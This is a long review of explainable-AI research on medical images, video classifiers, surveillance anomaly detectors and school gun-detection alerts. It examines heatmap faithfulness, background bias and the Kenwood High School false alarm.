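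Practice is the most likely reason for the unusually large benefit in the 2026 mammography study, because the randomised experiment on nearly the same task found little effect. The explanation remains uncertain, though, since the experiment was small for the relevant comparison, used drawings instead of Grad-CAM heatmaps, and showed readers the heatmap only if they asked for it. A trial that varied the reading order and used a network's real errors could settle the question.

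### Faster agreement without better judgement

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of explanation rather than asking whether explanations help at all. A local explanation, such as a heatmap, highlights the parts of a patient's image that most influenced the AI's diagnosis. A global explanation describes how the AI reaches a diagnosis in general. In this study, it consisted of similar images from earlier patients. The 220 physicians in the study, including 132 radiologists, were given eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI.

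| AI's advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations helped physicians when the AI's advice was correct, and physicians also spent less time considering the advice. They did not protect against incorrect advice; when the advice was wrong, more than three-quarters of the diagnoses were too. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, these figures give an average accuracy of about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones. A hospital that looked only at the average would prefer local explanations and might not notice how badly its doctors did in the 10% of cases where the AI was wrong.

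The researchers measured trust by behaviour as well as by questionnaire. Physicians were quicker to accept or reject advice that came with a local explanation, whether or not the advice was correct, and the researchers call this "simple trust". The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident the physicians said they were or how useful they found the AI, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in their behaviour.

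In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested 116 dermatologists with an AI that marks regions of a mole and names the features it found there, such as an irregular border. The dermatologists reported more confidence and trust with these explanations than with the same kind of advice without them, but they were not significantly more accurate.

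A 2025 follow-up with 76 dermatologists did find that explanations improved accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over AI advice without them. The explanations in both studies went beyond a heatmap, which marks an area but gives the reader no specific claim to reject. They named features, such as "irregular border", that a dermatologist could check against the mole and disagree with.

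## From single images to video: where and when

A video classifier takes a clip, a sequence of frames, and returns a score for each action or event it has learned. The score may depend on a place in the picture, a moment, a movement or the order of events. If a classifier labels a clip "theft", it may have responded to the shop shelf, the second when a hand reaches it, the speed of the hand, or the bag being fuller afterwards.

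The simplest explanation is a heatmap for every frame, played over the footage. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, point out that a viewer can't tell from this whether a region is highlighted because of how it looks or because of how it changes. The order of events is even harder to show. If a clip of someone putting a plate down is played backwards, it shows someone picking it up. A network that scored each frame separately would produce the same heatmaps for both clips, in reverse order. A network has to compare frames to tell the clips apart, and a heatmap over a single frame can't show that comparison.

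In 2017, Srinivasan and colleagues made an early attempt to show "when" as well as "where", using LRP to explain why a classifier had labelled a clip "sit-up". As Samek and colleagues describe the result, the relevance lay mostly around the person's upper body and rose in the frames where the person moved up or down. However, this classifier read motion vectors, not pixels. Motion vectors record how far each block of the picture has shifted, so the classifier had little except movement to go on and the result could hardly have been different. Most later networks read pixels and can use either appearance or movement.

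### Taking the still picture away

A 3D convolutional network slides small cube-shaped filters through the stack of frames, so each filter can mix appearance with movement. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to separate the two by subtraction. They computed a relevance map for a 16-frame clip with a variant of LRP. Then they repeated one frame to make a motionless clip and computed a second map for the same action. Subtracting the second map from the first left the relevance of movement in that frame.

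Suppose a pull-up bar has a relevance of 5 in the real clip and 6 in the still one, while the person's arm has 5 and 1. Subtracting the still clip's relevance from the real clip's leaves −1 for the bar and 4 for the arm. The results for the actual pull-up clip were similar. The metal frame, the background and a watermark came out negative, and the body and head stood out at the top and bottom of the exercise.

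The weakness is that the still clips are different inputs, and the network gave them different labels. Of four stills from the pull-up clip, it classified one as wall push-ups, one as a golf swing and two as a weightlifting move. The researchers call their split an approximation. Their follow-up paper, *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020), adds that the network had never seen frozen clips in training, so maps made from them can't be trusted to be faithful.

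The 2020 method detects change in the heatmap without altering the footage. A filter measures how sharply the relevance of each point changes from one frame to the next, and the program keeps only the points where the change exceeds four standard deviations. Hiley and colleagues tried this on 1,010 videos. The share of highlighted points that lay on something moving rose from 28% to 41% with the LRP variant and from 28% to 36% with Grad-CAM.

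The points that survived the filter held 10.5% of the relevance in the LRP maps and 2.6% in the Grad-CAM maps. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the relevance was static, so the network relied mostly on the setting. It may well do so, but the method exaggerates how much. At most one value in 16 can lie four standard deviations from the average, so the filter discards nearly every point however the network works. Grad-CAM's grid also had only two time steps for the 16 frames, so its maps could show little change over time.

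A more serious problem is that a heatmap can move even if the network ignores movement. If a network recognises a white ball by its colour, the hot area follows the ball across the picture. Each point heats up and cools down as the ball passes, so the filter keeps the hot area, which then counts as a success in the comparison with moving areas. Hiley and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for checking their maps.

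Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, used LRP to measure the span of time a network draws on. For each frame, they found the shortest run of neighbouring frames that held 97.5% of the relevance. One 3D network, given 16 frames spread over a clip, used about 6.6 of them for YouTube clips and 8.2 for clips of people handling objects, where order matters more. Giving networks more frames mostly added short-range information. If this carries over to security footage, a network may fail to connect a person putting down a bag with the same person leaving much later. These estimates depend on how accurately LRP assigns relevance.

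### One mask for where, another for when

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, separate the two questions by editing the clip. Their appearance mask has a value for every place in every frame, and their motion mask has one value per frame. A program adjusts both masks over 500 rounds. In each round, it

1. blurs the places that the appearance mask rejects,
2. replaces each frame that the motion mask rejects with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps,
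3. runs the unchanged classifier on the edited clip, and
4. adjusts the masks to keep the original prediction likely while marking as little as possible.

The kitchen classifiers in the study describe an action with a verb and a noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The program therefore minimises

−log(probability of the noun) − log(probability of the verb) + penalties

The noun is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the verb is meant to guide the motion mask. The penalties discourage masks that are large or ragged, as well as appearance marks on rejected frames.

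Vasu and colleagues measured fidelity by the share of clips that keep their label when only the marked evidence remains, and by the share that lose their label when the marked evidence is removed. Higher is better for both. The table gives the results for a convolutional network. Extremal Perturbation and STEP are older methods that learn a single mask for place and time. The researchers added a frame mask to each for this comparison.

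| Clips | Method | Where: label kept | Where: label lost | When: label kept | When: label lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ (cooking) | Extremal Perturbation | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| | STEP | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| | Two masks | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 (cooking) | Extremal Perturbation | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | STEP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
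| | Two masks | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Something-Something V2 (handling objects) | Extremal Perturbation | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| | STEP | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| | Two masks | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The new method's advantage is finding the frames that matter in cooking clips. Removing the frames it chose changed the label in 82% and 62% of the clips, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. STEP did better at choosing regions of the picture to remove, but its masks covered 61% to 79% of the picture, while the new method's covered 10% to 23%.

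The most informative result in the table is the 0.13 for Something-Something V2, which has classes that depend on movement, such as pushing an object from left to right or from right to left. The motion mask kept about 22% of the eight frames, fewer than two on average, and those frames were enough to preserve the label in only 13% of clips. A still picture of a hand on a cup doesn't show which way the cup is moving. The method therefore works best when the action can be recognised from one or two frames, and its explanations are least complete when movement matters most.

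The two masks are also less separate than they appear. The researchers measured what influenced each mask and found that the noun affected the motion mask about as strongly as the verb did. Something-Something V2 has no separate noun and verb labels, so the program instead makes the motion mask favour frames with a lot of movement. In a test on 50 clips, the mask's correlation with the amount of movement was 0.37 with this adjustment and −0.21 without it. On this dataset, the motion mask therefore partly shows movement in the footage, whether or not the classifier used it.

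Vasu and colleagues also used the masks to look for shortcuts. They grouped 200 cooking clips by predicted verb and checked which verbs seemed to need almost no frames. For "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames, while the classifier stayed about 90% confident. The classifier may recognise washing from a sink and running water. The finding is based on five clips, and the researchers offer this shortcut only as a hypothesis, to be tested by freezing the whole clip at its most important frame.

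Another reason for caution is that the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames per clip over five clips, so it kept none in at least one of them. In that case, the replacement formula can only copy from rejected frames, and it may copy different ones into different places, so some movement could survive the edit.

### Following a network's memory back to its frames

State-space models process a clip patch by patch and carry a fixed-size memory forward. At every step, the old memory fades by some amount and the new patch adds to it. The READ method (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the final memory came from each patch.

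As a simplified example, suppose a network reads three frames in reverse order, each frame adds 4 to the memory, and the memory halves at every step. The final memory is

4 × ¼ + 4 × ½ + 4 = 7

so frame 3 contributed 1, frame 2 contributed 2 and frame 1 contributed 4. READ calculates such shares exactly within each block of the network. It then estimates how much each share moved the score for the predicted class, which is approximate because later blocks transform what earlier ones produce. The method needs only one ordinary run of the network. A version that saves memory used 0.06 GB beyond normal classification, compared with 7.01 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP, which adapts LRP to these models.

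The example also shows why the first frame can look important whatever it contains. In VideoMamba, the network the researchers tested, the scan that feeds the classifier reads the first frame last, so its influence has almost no time to fade. On 300 YouTube clips of 16 frames, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% of cases and READ in 28%, against about 6% by chance. When Trędowicz and colleagues gave the network pure noise, MambaLRP's scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last. READ's scores showed no such decline with one version of the network and a weaker decline with another.

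A heatmap that highlights the first frame most may still be faithful to the network, since that frame may contribute most to the network's memory. But a guard who sees the opening second of a clip highlighted will assume the highlight reflects the footage rather than the order in which the network processes the frames.

On instructional videos with marked times for each step, READ's highest-ranked frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on network size, compared with 47% to 50% for MambaLRP and 44% to 52% for a random frame. READ did better than both, but not by enough to be relied on to find the relevant moment. In tests that removed and restored parts of the clip, READ ranked whole frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets, while MambaLRP ranked locations better on all three.

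### Why deletion is harder in video

In a video, whatever replaces a deleted part has to look natural beside the frames before and after, as well as beside the rest of the picture. Blank frames fit in badly. Hiley and colleagues repeated frames instead in their 2019 study because a sudden cut to black would have created false information about change over time. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this effect, using a method that scores how natural the changes between a video's frames are. Inserting a black or white frame lowered the score strongly, while common timing distortions left it fairly stable.

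Vasu and colleagues note that other ways of filling in removed frames have faults too. Shuffling frames creates paths that no object took, and blending them leaves ghost images. They chose to freeze frames because this removes movement instead of inventing it. Freezing can still leave a jump. In one of their clips, with frames numbered 0 to 7, the motion mask kept only frames 3 and 6. Under the nearest-frame rule, the edited clip shows frame 3 five times and then frame 6 three times, so anything that moved between those two frames changes position in a single step.

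Neighbouring frames also carry much the same evidence, so deleting one may change nothing. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by approximating Shapley values, which average the effect of restoring a stretch of the clip over different orders of restoration. Suppose either of two short stretches is enough to raise a score from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. When the stretches are restored one at a time, whichever comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.4.

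Lan and colleagues studied detectors that report when an action starts and ends. They found that the evidence for an action's label does not reliably determine where the detector places the action's start and end. An explanation of the label "fight" might therefore not help explain why a detector placed the start of the fight ten seconds too late.

Some tests deliberately use unnatural edits to learn about a network rather than a single clip. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) describes several for video detectors. One, which needs no heatmap, shuffles every frame except the one the detector has to judge. If accuracy holds up, the detector relies mainly on that frame. If accuracy falls, it relies on frame order.

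A newer option is to generate a replacement for what was removed. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, do this for surveillance detectors, which usually take as input a list of numbers summarising each stretch of video (its features) rather than the pixels. Their system describes a clip as chains of agents, actions and outcomes. A generative model then rebuilds the features twice, once from the full description and once with part of it removed. The researchers compare the detector's scores for the two versions. Because both are rebuilt, the effect of rebuilding largely cancels out.

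As a control, they removed the same number of items at random. This altered the features about as much as removing the chains that led to an outcome, but changed the scores of all six detectors far less. The contrast disappeared when they dropped a training rule that pushes apart descriptions with and without those chains, so it depends partly on how they built the tool. The method also can't produce an edited video, because it generates features, not frames.

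Donor footage would be easier to inspect. With a fixed camera, a tester could cover a person with the same patch of floor recorded a minute earlier, if the light and shadows matched. Trędowicz and colleagues instead copied internal values from a donor clip into the network's processing of another clip. Copying one set of values, which does not combine information across time, usually made the network give the second clip the donor clip's label. This shows where in the network the label is decided, but not which part of the footage led to it.

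### From kitchens and sports to fixed cameras

Apart from D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, who used real footage of crimes, the studies above tested heatmaps and masks on videos of cooking, sport and object handling, and on web clips. Most of these clips show someone performing a recognisable action close to the camera. Security footage differs from them in several ways that could change the results.

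A fixed camera shows the same background for months, so within its footage the background can't be used to tell a fight from an ordinary evening. In footage from many cameras, the background can predict fights if some of the cameras recorded most of them, just as the hospital predicted pneumonia in the chest X-ray collections. A fixed view also makes movement in the scene easier to measure, because the camera itself doesn't move.

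Distant targets look very small in video. The networks that Vasu and colleagues explained take frames of 224×224 pixels, so a person 40 pixels tall in a picture 1,080 pixels high would shrink to about 8 pixels. The team's appearance mask starts with cells 7 pixels wide, which the program then smooths. The mask could therefore show roughly where the person is, but not what they are holding.

Low light adds noise that flickers from frame to frame. A filter that responds to change over time could pick up this flicker as well as real movement. Freezing the video on one frame removes both, so a drop in the score might mean that the network relied on the movement or that it had not been trained on night footage this still.

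Events also last longer. Eight frames spread evenly over ten minutes are 75 seconds apart, so a whole robbery could fall between two of them. Vasu and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for interactions that extend beyond eight frames. A system could instead examine short clips one after another, but then no single heatmap would cover both someone leaving a bag and their failure to come back for it.

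## Surveillance anomaly detectors that respond to the background

A video anomaly detector scores stretches of footage for how unusual or threatening they are, and a security system can raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Someone would have to watch every training video closely to mark when each crime begins and ends, so most developers give each video a single label, "anomaly" or "normal". The detector must then find the unusual stretch itself. Researchers call this weakly supervised training.

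### One label for a whole video

The usual technique is multiple instance learning. In its conventional form, as Karim, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Learning Where and When* (2026), a program cuts the video into short segments, here of 16 frames, and the detector gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. Only the K highest scores count, and each of them adds a penalty:

penalty = −log(score) if the video's label is "anomaly"

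penalty = −log(1 − score) if the video's label is "normal"

Training adjusts the detector to make these penalties small. Suppose K = 1 and a robbery video has four segments, with the robbery in the third. One detector responds to the robbery and scores the segments 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Another responds only to the dimly lit shop and scores all four 0.9. Both have a highest score of 0.9, so both receive a penalty of about 0.11. Training penalises the second detector more heavily only if the normal videos include dimly lit shops, where a score of 0.9 would receive a penalty of 2.3.

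Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, describe how detectors come to favour anomalous segments with simple surroundings. As a result, the detectors raise false alarms on normal footage that looks similar to those segments and miss anomalies that look different.

The standard test can hide this because it pools the frames of all test videos and computes one AUROC for ranking anomalous frames above normal ones. Suppose a detector gives every frame of a crime video 0.9 and every frame of a normal video 0.1, and 80% of the normal frames come from normal videos. Each anomalous frame then scores higher than 80% of normal frames and ties with the rest, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, even though the detector cannot distinguish a robbery from the quiet minutes before it in the same video.

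*Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026) measured the difference on UCF-Crime, a public collection of real surveillance footage of crimes and accidents. Across 16 trained detectors, AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 when frames from all videos were pooled, and from 0.68 to 0.87 when frames were compared only with others from the same video. One detector, DSANet, fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Even a good detector would probably show some of this drop, because the seconds before a fight look more like the fight than footage from another camera does. But a guard needs the within-video ranking, because an alarm has to distinguish an incident from the same camera's ordinary footage.

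### Evidence of background bias

Later work cites Liu and Ma (2019), *Exploring Background-bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, for this problem. According to Karim and colleagues, Liu and Ma drew boxes around the anomalous events in UCF-Crime and found that detectors often relied on the surroundings instead of the event. Liu and Ma also introduced a measure called temporal IoU. In each frame that contains an anomaly, it compares the region the detector marks with the box, so it measures location despite its name.

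Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing to Debias*, reproduce results for Liu and Ma's detector and several general video networks:

| Detector | AUROC | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|
| C3D | 0.701 | 7.2% |
| 3D ResNet | 0.775 | 10.3% |
| Non-local network | 0.789 | 12.2% |
| Liu and Ma | 0.820 | 16.4% |

The non-local network ranked frames fairly well, but the regions it marked barely overlapped with the events. Even Liu and Ma's detector, which was trained with location labels, reached only 16.4% overlap.

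Low overlap is expected if a detector relies on the background, but it does not prove that the detector does. A coarse map can surround the right person and still overlap poorly with the box. A detector might also respond to bystanders outside the box who are running away, which is real evidence of an attack. Showing dependence on the background requires changing the background, or comparing backgrounds while nothing unusual is happening.

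Abdulaziz and Bondarev made the second kind of comparison. They grouped the UCF-Crime videos by twelve properties, such as resolution, camera height and crowd density, and examined anomaly scores only for the normal videos. If a property had no effect, a normal video from one group would outscore a normal video from the other group half the time.

Every detector responded to resolution and colour encoding. Depending on the detector, videos in one resolution group scored higher than those in the other 56% to 71% of the time. For colour encoding, the range was 53% to 83%. Location type, crowd density and whether several activities happened at once also shifted most detectors' scores, but by less. The camera's field of view had almost no effect.

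These are associations, so resolution itself may not be the cause. Cameras with different resolutions may also film different kinds of places. Abdulaziz and Bondarev also found that the bias rarely inflated the ability to separate anomalous frames from normal ones, except with colour encoding, because it raised or lowered the scores of both together. The bias could still be a problem in a control room that uses one threshold for all its cameras, because a camera whose ordinary footage scores high will repeatedly raise false alarms.

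Of the 16 detectors, GS-MoE responded most strongly to colour encoding and was also the most accurate, both on pooled frames and within videos. A detector can therefore be highly accurate and still respond to how the footage was recorded.

Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues warn that a detector may flag ordinary life in poor neighbourhoods as suspicious if its training videos of robberies come disproportionately from those neighbourhoods.

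One remedy is to direct the detector towards the people and objects involved. Landi, Snoek and Cucchiara drew boxes on 100 UCF-Crime videos for *Anomaly Locality in Video Surveillance* (2019), and their experiments support looking at small regions instead of whole frames. With a fixed camera, a program can also compare each frame with the empty scene and keep only what has changed. *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (2023) notes that this fails when the camera moves. Even with a fixed camera, this comparison would not remove the effects of resolution or colour encoding, which affect the people as much as the background.

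### The encoder between the pixels and the score

Many of these detectors score features computed by a separate network, the encoder, instead of pixels. The encoder is usually "frozen", meaning its weights stay fixed while the detector trains. Two common encoders are I3D, which produces 1,024 numbers per segment, and CLIP, which produces 512.

The encoder seems to cause much of the scene bias. Abdulaziz and Bondarev trained the same minimal detector on the features of three encoders. It responded to mostly the same properties as the elaborate detectors did, in the same directions. With I3D features, it responded to colour encoding nearly as strongly as GS-MoE did. The size of the bias varied more between encoders than between detectors.

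Encoders may have learned to rely on the background from the videos used to train them. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020) reports that a network trained on only three frames per clip reached 85% accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human action clips. An encoder can therefore learn to recognise many actions from the setting, with little need for information about movement.

This arrangement makes a pixel heatmap harder to produce and interpret. Gradients can pass through a frozen encoder, so a program with access to both networks can compute a heatmap. But researchers often work from stored features without rerunning the encoder, and they also average those features. Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues, for example, compress every video into 200 segments. In a ten-minute video, each segment covers three seconds, or about 90 frames at 30 frames per second, and a heatmap has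 to divide one score among all of them.

A map also shows where a feature came from but not which property of the picture it recorded. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev object to Grad-CAM on this ground, saying that it captures spatial correlation rather than what the score depends on. If a bright area covers a man at a shop counter, the features there may record his movements, the counter or the graininess of the recording. Resolution and colour encoding affect every pixel, so their effect would be spread thinly over the map, as the effect of a scanner's contrast is on an X-ray.

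### Heatmaps on assaults and shootings

*Localizing to Debias* nevertheless presents heatmaps as evidence that a detector has found the event. In that paper, Abdulaziz and colleagues built a detector with two branches. One scores segments of the video over time. The other divides the picture into patches, discards those that seem irrelevant and scores the rest. The heatmaps come from these patch scores. The paper shows heatmaps for events including an assault, an arrest and a shooting, and describes some of them as more precise than the bounding boxes.

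The patch branch is designed to favour movement. The program encodes each patch's short stretch of video forwards and backwards, and takes half the difference between the two encodings as the patch's motion. A patch in which nothing changes is the same in both directions, so its motion is zero. Training rewards the network for keeping patches with a lot of motion. This should help with a fight, but a passing car would count for much more than a victim lying still. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge that background motion in normal scenes can make the maps misleading.

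They measured localisation by temporal IoU, which was 26.3% on the frames that Liu and Ma had annotated, compared with 16.4% for Liu and Ma's detector. It was 14.6% on all the anomalous test frames, using new boxes that were deliberately steadier. The maps have improved, but most of the marked area still does not coincide with the event.

Temporal IoU also ignores false alarms, because it covers only frames that contain an anomaly. Karim and colleagues' detector, which scores a 7×7 grid of patches, reached 40.5% on UCF-Crime, but they point out that a detector could mark a region in every frame of every video without being penalized. They therefore added two measures that count false detections, although an overlap of just 10% counts as a success under these measures.

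None of these measures tests faithfulness. Abdulaziz and colleagues did not remove the hot patches to see whether the score over time fell, and since that score comes from the other branch, the map does not necessarily explain it. One of their experiments shows that the network can get better at detecting when an anomaly occurs while getting worse at locating it in the frame. Fading patches out gradually instead of discarding them raised average precision, which rewards putting the correct items near the top of a ranking, from 37.1 to 42.8 for frames but lowered it from 25.8 to 18.7 for patches.

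The paper also tests whether the patch branch reduces scene bias, using the comparison of normal videos described above. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.113 to 0.100 with one encoder and from 0.093 to 0.080 with I3D. The improvement is small, and the experiments used a single random seed. With the first encoder, the detector with heatmaps still depended more on the scene than the minimal detector, which produces no heatmap and had a deviation of 0.086. A guard who assumed that the detector with heatmaps was the less dependent of the two would have been wrong.

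### Rebuilding the features without the event

If the score depends on features, it makes sense to change the features and see how the score responds. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev do this by rebuilding a video's features from a description of agents, actions and outcomes. Their study comes from the same university group as the two Abdulaziz papers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which can write text about images, lists the agents, actions and outcomes in each training video and links them. A chain might run from "person" through "hits window" to "window broken".
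2. A network learns to predict this description from the video's features and to condense it into a summary of 512 numbers.
3. A generative model adds noise to the features and learns to restore them with the help of the summary.
4. In the audit, the detector scores the features restored with the full summary and those restored with part of the description missing.

The researchers report the difference in pooled AUROC between the two versions. One point in the table is 0.01 of AUROC, and a negative number means the AUROC rose. The detectors used CLIP features of UCF-Crime videos.

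| Detector | Outcome chains removed | Same number of random items removed | Content of other videos swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.8 | −1.5 | 37.5 |
| UR-DMU | 5.2 | −0.7 | 4.0 |
| RTFM | 6.8 | 0.9 | 16.5 |
| DSANet | 4.2 | −1.2 | 37.5 |
| VadCLIP | 6.5 | 1.1 | 22.6 |
| GlanceVAD | 5.1 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

Restoring the features with the full description changed the AUROC by no more than 0.3 points, so the rebuilding itself had little effect. Removing the outcome chains lowered every detector's AUROC more than removing random items did, and all six confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. The intervals are wide, however. VadCLIP's runs from 0.5 to 22.8 points.

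On anomalous videos alone, removing the chains caused an average drop of 10.5 points and removing random items caused none, although both moved the features about equally far. The random removals are a better control than most deletion tests on images have. The swaps in the last column had no such control, so their results, the largest in the table, are the hardest to interpret and may partly reflect how far the swaps moved the features.

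The result depends heavily on the training rule that pushes the summary of an anomalous video away from the summary of the same video without its outcome chains. Without this rule, removing the chains lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 2.2 points, which was not clearly different from the effect of removing random items. When the researchers also gave the generative model a similar rule, random removals became very damaging. They lowered RTFM's AUROC by 42.5 points, while removing the chains raised it slightly. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev concluded that this version measured the generator's reaction to unfamiliar input, and they left the rule out of the generator.

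The remaining rule uses the video labels to identify normal videos and keeps their summaries with and without the chains close together. The tool therefore learns to treat crime footage and ordinary footage differently before any detector receives the features. The random removals match the number of items and roughly the distance moved, but not the direction, so some of the loss could come from the direction in which the tool has learned to move crime footage. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev interpret the change as dependence on the content that the description controls, not as proof that they removed a particular concept.

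They also state that the method does not measure dependence on the background. Training had forced the summary to stay almost the same when the items outside every outcome chain were missing, so removing those items left the detectors with almost the same features and changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 points. This small change is therefore not evidence that the detectors ignore the background, and it does not contradict Liu and Ma.

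The outcome chains in the descriptions include ordinary events as well as crimes, and the audit removes all of them. When the researchers had three vision-language models describe the same videos, the models largely agreed on the agents, actions and outcomes but hardly agreed on the links between them, so another model's chains could have led the audit to remove different content.

Finally, the audit describes a detector's behaviour over a whole collection and cannot reliably explain a single alarm. Removing one item from an outcome chain raised the AUROC by less than 0.3 points. On individual videos, removing an item sometimes lowered most of the scores but improved the ranking of frames.

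### Captions that the score does not follow

Some newer systems explain an alarm in words. A sentence such as "a man takes cash from the counter and runs" is easier to check than a heatmap, but it may be no more closely connected to the score than the heatmap is.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tested this with Holmes-VAU, a system that produces captions and anomaly scores. They gave it three of its developers' example videos, each once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt about which anomalies would occur if some element of the scene were absent.

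In a video of an earthquake, the first caption described a sudden car accident. When the prompt excluded the earthquake, the caption described a normal street. The anomaly score stayed below 0.2 throughout both runs, so it did not indicate the accident described in the first caption. In a video of a storm, the system described a tornado with strong winds even when the prompt told it to leave out the wind. In a robbery video, it mentioned the person the prompt had told it to ignore. The scores again hardly changed.

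Three videos are too few to show how common this is, and a steady score is not a fault in itself, because the hypothetical question did not change the footage. The test does show that the caption can change while the score stays the same, so the caption is not reliable evidence of what caused the alarm. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev name one exception, VERA, which calculates its score using learned questions about the footage.

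A caption can also be wrong about the scene, or too vague to check. "An old man in a white shirt" does not identify anyone if two people fit the description. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark that ties 3,445 captions to particular people and objects in eight video collections. Annotators marked who caused each event and who or what it affected. A program traced the outlines of these people and objects from frame to frame, and a vision-language model described their appearance and movement.

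The systems Song and colleagues tested did badly. The best overall used Qwen3-VL to find and describe the participants and a second model to trace them. Its outlines had an average IoU of 37% for perpetrators but only 8% for victims and other targets, and its caption scores fell from 25.9 to 4.7 between the two groups. The team suggests that victims are harder because their reactions are subtler and other people or objects often hide them. On one collection of pedestrian videos, the same system wrongly named an average of 9.5 participants per video.

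Another system, VideoGLaMM, outlined participants in traffic accidents with an IoU of 42% but scored only 3.7 for its captions, so it often found the right vehicle and described it wrongly. These were fairly small models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. One language model assigned the caption scores by comparing the captions with descriptions that another model wrote, so the scores partly reflect agreement between models.

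The benchmark tests whether a caption fits the scene, but even an accurate caption could have nothing to do with the anomaly score. If a detector raised an alarm because of a camera's colour encoding, a separate model could accurately describe a man withdrawing money, and the guard would probably assume that the man had caused the alarm. To check whether he had, a tester could use the benchmark's outlines to replace him with earlier footage of the same patch of floor when it was empty, then run the detector again and see whether the score fell.

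## Gun alarms and face matches

Gun detectors have a narrower task than anomaly detectors. They search camera footage for one kind of object and raise an alert when something resembles it. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell such systems to American schools, and both have employees check the image before passing on an alert. Omnilert's system covers more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

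### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The company's monitoring team looked at an image, decided that it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand, and forwarded it with a short video and the camera's location, as The Banner reported. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

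Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

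Police pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

The software and Omnilert's reviewers both made a mistake, but the district's safety staff canceled the alert within two minutes. The armed response happened because the principal acted on the canceled alert. Under the district's rules, only the safety staff could confirm or cancel an alert, and everyone else received it only for information. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department.

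According to The Banner, the principal opened the video from a text message, paused it and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, alleges that after viewing the video, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police.

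A screenshot of an alert shows the suspicious picture but not a cancellation sent in a separate message. If the alert had included a heatmap, the screenshot would have shown it too, and a bright patch over Allen's hand might have made the cancelled alert more convincing. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, avoids this problem by sending alerts only to its security team, which contacts a principal if it needs to identify a student.

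Accounts differ on what the software responded to. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. In a report, the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and denied that the software had flagged the packet alone. Matthews' summary of the findings also includes the object's reflective properties.

A heatmap could not easily show whether the software had responded to the hand, the packet or the reflection, because all three were in the same part of the picture. It would show only that the software had responded to something there, which is not in dispute. Editing the footage would be more informative. A tester could remove the packet but leave the hand in the same position, or dull the reflection, and see whether the score fell.

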